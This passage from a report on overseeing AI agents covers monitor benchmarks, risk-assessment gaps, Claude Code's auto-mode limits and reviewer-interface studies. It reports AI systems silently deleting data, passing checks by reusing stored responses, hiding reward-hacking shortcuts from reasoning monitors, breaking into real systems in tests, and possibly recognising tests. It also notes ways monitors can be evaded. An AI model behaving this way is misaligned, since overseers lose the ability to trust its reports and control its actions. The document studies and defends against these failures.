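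The study's projects were smaller than real ones, and the researchers had planted all the defects. But the participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that every requirement was met, and most of the silent defects still got through.

### Decisions that users never saw

An agent can also make a choice that the user would want to know about and never mention it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to measure whether monitors can find such choices. It has three sets of 100 software cases:

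- In the first, the researchers removed requirements from a project's description, and the monitor had to find what the code did without instructions.
- In the second, they made five changes to each project that contradicted its description but passed all its existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning when it should require an exact match.
- The third uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor saw only what came before the objection.

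Eight language models served as monitors. When they read the original material, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for understanding the changes in the second set. In the third set, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Other language models graded the monitors' understanding, so shared blind spots could affect those scores too. The evidence measure uses a fixed rule.

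The monitors did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three of them, the share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest third. An interface that displayed one overall figure would overstate the monitor's performance on long sessions, which are also the hardest for people to read themselves.

Sun and colleagues then organised the evidence before the monitor saw it. A program that uses no language model groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded in a session, and links each item to the original record. The monitor reads the resulting outline and makes the judgement. All eight monitors found correct evidence in more sessions this way, though the best did so in only 61% of them. In the second set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for understanding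 the change stayed at 0.60.

The researchers also added this kind of review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. Codex disclosed all five key issues with the review and none without it. In one task, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed by reusing a stored response, without contacting the service. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the passing check didn't show what people would assume. Five chosen cases can't establish how often the review would help or how many false alarms it would raise.

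### What a clean result rules out

Outside assessors face the same difficulty when they find no sign of a problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

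How much a "low" risk rating should reassure a reader depends on how often the method misses high risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high and uses a method that always reports "low" when the risk is low. If the method also reports "low" in 90% of high-risk cases, that result reduces the suspicion only to about 9%. If it does so in only 10% of high-risk cases, the suspicion falls to about 1%. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which case applies.

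A search can also miss a problem because it covers too little. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

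### Four additions to the display

An interface can't detect every failure of this kind, but it can show what a signal is based on. The table lists four ways to do this and applies them to the cases above.

| Display | Example | Would have revealed | Would not have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours covered | "Counts only shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning" | That Google's count left out silent shortcuts | That silent shortcuts were increasing |
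| Conditions never tested | "No check includes a refund" | Where to look in the billing task | Whether the refund code was wrong |
| Disagreement between independent signals | "Mentions down 61%, signs in solutions up 26%" | That Google's count no longer tracked shortcuts | Harms that every signal misses |
| Contact with training | "The grader could read the reasoning" | A reason to doubt the fall in mentions | The coding defects, which had another cause |

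A statement of coverage has to be specific. Participants in the coding study had a general warning about the checks, and most silent defects still got through. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems explain what a passed check establishes and highlight untested requirements, though they didn't test such a display. In the AgentMonBench example, even "scoring: tested" would mislead, because the tests couldn't distinguish an exact match from a similar meaning, so the display would have to state which behaviours the tests can distinguish.

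Assessors can also state what their reports cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. An oversight interface could similarly list the records a monitor did not receive.

People can list only the gaps they know about. The label "141,000 transcripts scanned" would have shown how large Anthropic's first search was, but not that relevant transcripts were missing. Comparing the scanned transcripts with a complete list of test runs could have exposed the gap. A behaviour marked "tested" may also need a qualification, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company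 believes.

Disagreement is most informative when the signals come from different kinds of evidence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training experiments with known shortcuts and plots the actual rate of hacking alongside a count of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, so readers can see the two lines separate. Outside an experiment, nobody knows all the possible shortcuts, so the measured rate is incomplete too. When signals agree, the interface should show what they have in common, for example "2 monitors agree, same developer, both read the reasoning". When they disagree, it should state the conflict. A message such as "Expected total 0, program returned 50" might have helped the participants who produced the right evidence but misread it.

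In Google's case, the most direct warning would have been a record of whether training had acted on the reasoning, but only if software had created it. The penalty reached the reasoning by accident, so a team filling in a form would probably have reported that training had left the reasoning alone. A log of the text sent to the grader would have shown that it included the reasoning. The log still wouldn't show how much the signal had changed, which Google could estimate only by examining the solutions.

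## Tying a warning about the monitor to an action

A warning about a monitor reduces harm only if it leads someone to act differently. An operator who learns that a signal is unreliable but has nothing else to examine will probably carry on as before. A log showing that the grader could read the model's reasoning would have helped Google because its staff could have examined the model's solutions instead of its reasoning.

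### What an operator needs in order to respond

An operator needs another source of evidence to act on a warning. In the experiment with the overconfident AI, people who knew about the fault didn't make better decisions, because they still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The participants classified tissue samples, so they could compare the AI's recommendation with the sample. The comparison also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task.

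The operator also needs time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), when pathology experts followed wrong AI advice, their errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but the study recorded few such errors and could have missed an effect.

Operators also need the authority to act on a warning, and pressing the stop button shouldn't cost them a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who benefit from approving work should not review it, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

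Finally, the system needs a safe default in case nobody responds. An operator may be asleep or busy with another alarm, and an agent can take many actions before anyone steps in.

### Four states and their responses

The table gives a possible set of responses for the worked example's monitor.

| State | Display | Default action | Whom to tell | What restores normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
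| Working | "No alarms. Last check 10 seconds ago." | Hold flagged actions for review and let the rest run | The operator, for each alarm | Nothing to restore |
| Low confidence on this case | "Unsure whether the request covers this deletion" | Hold this action while the agent does other work | The user who set the task, or a better-informed reviewer | A decision on this action |
| Outside the tested range | "30% of today's actions use an untested language" | Send these actions to a second monitor and hold any that can't be undone | The team that maintains the monitor, with a notice to operators | A pass on 100 planted cases in the new language |
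| Failed | "No data since 14:32" | Hold actions that can't be undone and record the rest | The engineer on call and the operator | The monitor catches a planted case, then checks the recorded actions |

Low confidence applies to one action, so the response should affect only that action. The other two faults affect many actions at once, and an operator can't repair the monitor, so warnings about those faults must also reach someone who can.

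The test for restoring a monitor should be stricter than the test for raising a warning. The earlier rule raises a warning when the monitor catches 82 or fewer of 100 planted cases, so a monitor whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would still pass about 27% of the time. Requiring 88 catches would cut that chance to about 3%, although a monitor with the original 90% sensitivity would then fail about one test in five. The extra failures are acceptable because each one only extends the period of caution by a day, whereas a false pass could go unnoticed for weeks.

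### Stopping, slowing down, checking again or carrying on

Stopping every agent whenever the monitor fails may do more harm than good. Suppose that 300 of the worked example's 10,000 daily actions can't be undone, and that these cause 4 of the 10 harms. The table shows the downsides of each response if the monitor were down for a day, assuming that reviewers recognise every harm they see and that held actions go through the repaired monitor as usual.

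| Response | 300 actions that can't be undone | 9,700 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Let them run unchecked | 400 | 600 |
| Hold them until the monitor works again | 58, plus the cost of delay | 550, plus the cost of delay |
| Have a person review each one | 300 | 9,700 |

Holding the 300 riskier actions saves 342, or about 1.14 per action. Holding the others saves 50, or about 0.005 per action, so the downside of almost any delay would outweigh the benefit. A company could therefore get 87% of the benefit of a full stop by holding 3% of the actions.

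Reviewing the 300 actions by hand is a weaker response. It saves 100 if reviewers recognise every harm, and nothing if they recognise fewer than 75%.

Slowing the agents down reduces the number of harms per hour, but each action is as risky as before, so the same work eventually causes the same harm. Slowing down helps only if someone or something uses the extra time. For example, operators might catch up with their alarms, or deleted files might stay in a recoverable folder for a day.

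A second check suits unfamiliar cases, but it has to cost less than the harm it prevents. If 3,000 of the day's actions use an untested language and the base rate of harm is unchanged, three of them are harmful. Having a person review all 3,000 would cost 3,000 and prevent harms worth at most 300. A second monitor could be worthwhile if its total cost were less than 0.1 per action, but with a false-positive rate of 5%, reviewing false alarms would take up half of that 0.1. The second monitor should also be of a different kind, since similar models tend to miss the same harms.

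When a warning shows that the monitor is unreliable, it is reasonable to let actions continue and record them if someone can reverse them. The repaired monitor can check the recorded actions later, and staff can then undo any damage. A record is of little use for a leaked password or a payment to a stranger.

Claude Code's default for a failed check is close to the selective hold in the table. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code denies an action if the automatic check returns no verdict on it. Most file reading and editing inside the project folder doesn't go through the check, so the agent can continue that work.

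### Designs that make people check

Cognitive forcing functions are designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In an early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) asked people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing conditions, had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or make their own choice first.

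When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64% of their choices without forcing and 48% with forcing. Forcing raised the share of correct choices on these meals from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all meals, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, so the small overall difference implies that it lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. Some people seem to have rejected good advice as well as bad.

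Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The review *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

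*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on plans like those that agents present for approval. The researchers gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than none.

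Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice has stronger support. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before or after seeing the AI's advice. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first agreed with an expert panel 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the misleading advice in full less often (26% against 47%). When the advice was good, the two groups agreed with the panel 65% and 66% of the time, respectively. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss from judging first. Half of the advice was misleading, so the average benefit would be smaller with a more accurate AI.

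Order can also matter when people don't record a judgement. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people more if they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

Operators who see a case only when the monitor has flagged it can't easily judge the action before learning the monitor's verdict. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged actions would hide the verdict, but in the worked example it would add 509 reviews a day, and that extra work would outweigh the monitor's benefit. An option that needs fewer reviews is to show the action and the user's request first, and reveal the monitor's score and reasons only after the operator has recorded a view. The operator would still know that something had triggered an alarm, so the benefit could be smaller than in Yan's trial.

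### A faster interface that made people more confident

Another way to encourage checking is to link each claim about an agent's work to the evidence for it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) developed such an interface over three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

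In the first study, participants used the agent's existing interface, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants found the list of steps too long and repetitive to review.

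In the second study, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

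For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the agent's record, to screenshots and to the original websites. New participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

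The published averages imply that those two additional correct judgements came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, which matters because an operator who is surer of a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. With so few participants, all these effects are uncertain, and the estimated time saving could be due to chance.

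Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have raised confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface still ticked it. An interface could instead distinguish "reported by the agent" from "confirmed on the page", and leave a requirement unticked until a separate check had confirmed it. The researchers wrote the highlights by hand, so software that produced them automatically might do worse.

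### Claude Code's return to manual approval

Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change these limits, and auto mode resumes as soon as they approve the action in the prompt.

Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be three unrelated mistakes. At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured, independent errors would block all three actions in about one of every 16 million sets of three harmless actions. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. They could also mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Either way, it makes sense to ask a person who understands the project, because they may have information that the monitor lacks. But an agent that ran 5,000 harmless commands in one session would reach the limit of 20 through ordinary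 false alarms.

The rule depends on someone being present. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed. That engineer may return to a prompt without having seen what led to it. In unattended runs that have no way to ask for permission, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, and reaching the limit doesn't bring in a person.

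It also assumes that the person will judge the action better than the monitor did. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands when they saw an ordinary permission prompt. People may take more care over a prompt that follows several blocks, because it is rarer and more obviously unusual, but the experiment didn't test this. If they approve it out of habit, a single click runs the action and ends the manual review. A safer prompt would list the blocked actions with the reasons and require the user to choose separately whether to run the action and whether to resume auto mode.

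Most importantly, the rule responds only to a monitor that blocks too much. A monitor that wrongly approved everything would never reach either limit, so the company would need planted test cases to detect the failure.

### Better support for reviewers or fewer reviews

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They propose that reviewers make their own judgment first, answer questions such as what evidence would change their minds, and review finished work as a whole instead of approving each step. Employers could also plant errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining.

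They also warn that poor review could affect training, because developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent. If tired people keep approving whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later reviews worse. The argument is plausible, but they don't present a case in which this has happened.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every test again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, information about what the AI was good at, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with colleagues. Two groups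 deliberately left out a button for accepting each grade because they wanted overseers to look for the AI's mistakes instead of repeating its work. All four groups sorted or grouped the tests so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones.

These designs were paper sketches, and nobody measured whether they helped people catch errors. Some might do harm, such as those from two groups that gave the AI a friendly character, which Faas and colleagues note could increase bias.

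Better support has other drawbacks. Forced checks take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them less dependent on AI. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case is a form of workplace surveillance. It can also fail, since a reviewer who knows about the timer can wait before clicking. Rotating staff and practising without AI use working hours.

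One argument for moving routine checks to machines is that people catch so little. Anthropic's testers would refuse only about a third of dangerous commands even if forcing helped them as much as it helped Buçinca and colleagues' participants, while the automatic monitor blocked 89%. The comparison mixes very different tasks, but the gap is large. A monitor also doesn't tire, and developers can improve it for all users at once. Claude Code's monitor initially missed 12% of the AI safety company Apollo Research's attacks, which used invented misbehaviour. It missed 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

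Automation has drawbacks too. The remaining misses may go unseen because nobody else looks at those commands. Attackers can also search for a weakness that works against every user. People who rarely review anything get little practice. At the software company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions include a block, so a developer there may very rarely have to return to manual approval.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues' own list includes automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For routine commands, the evidence favours automated review. People are more useful when the right answer depends on information the monitor lacks, such as what the user meant.

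The main disagreement is about whether people who no longer do routine reviews can still handle the rare difficult ones. Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers' skills to fade without practice, while supporters of automation can reply that hundreds of pointless prompts are poor practice. Existing research doesn't settle this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. A company could test this by assigning some operators to routine reviews and others only to difficult cases, then comparing how many planted harms each group catches after several months.
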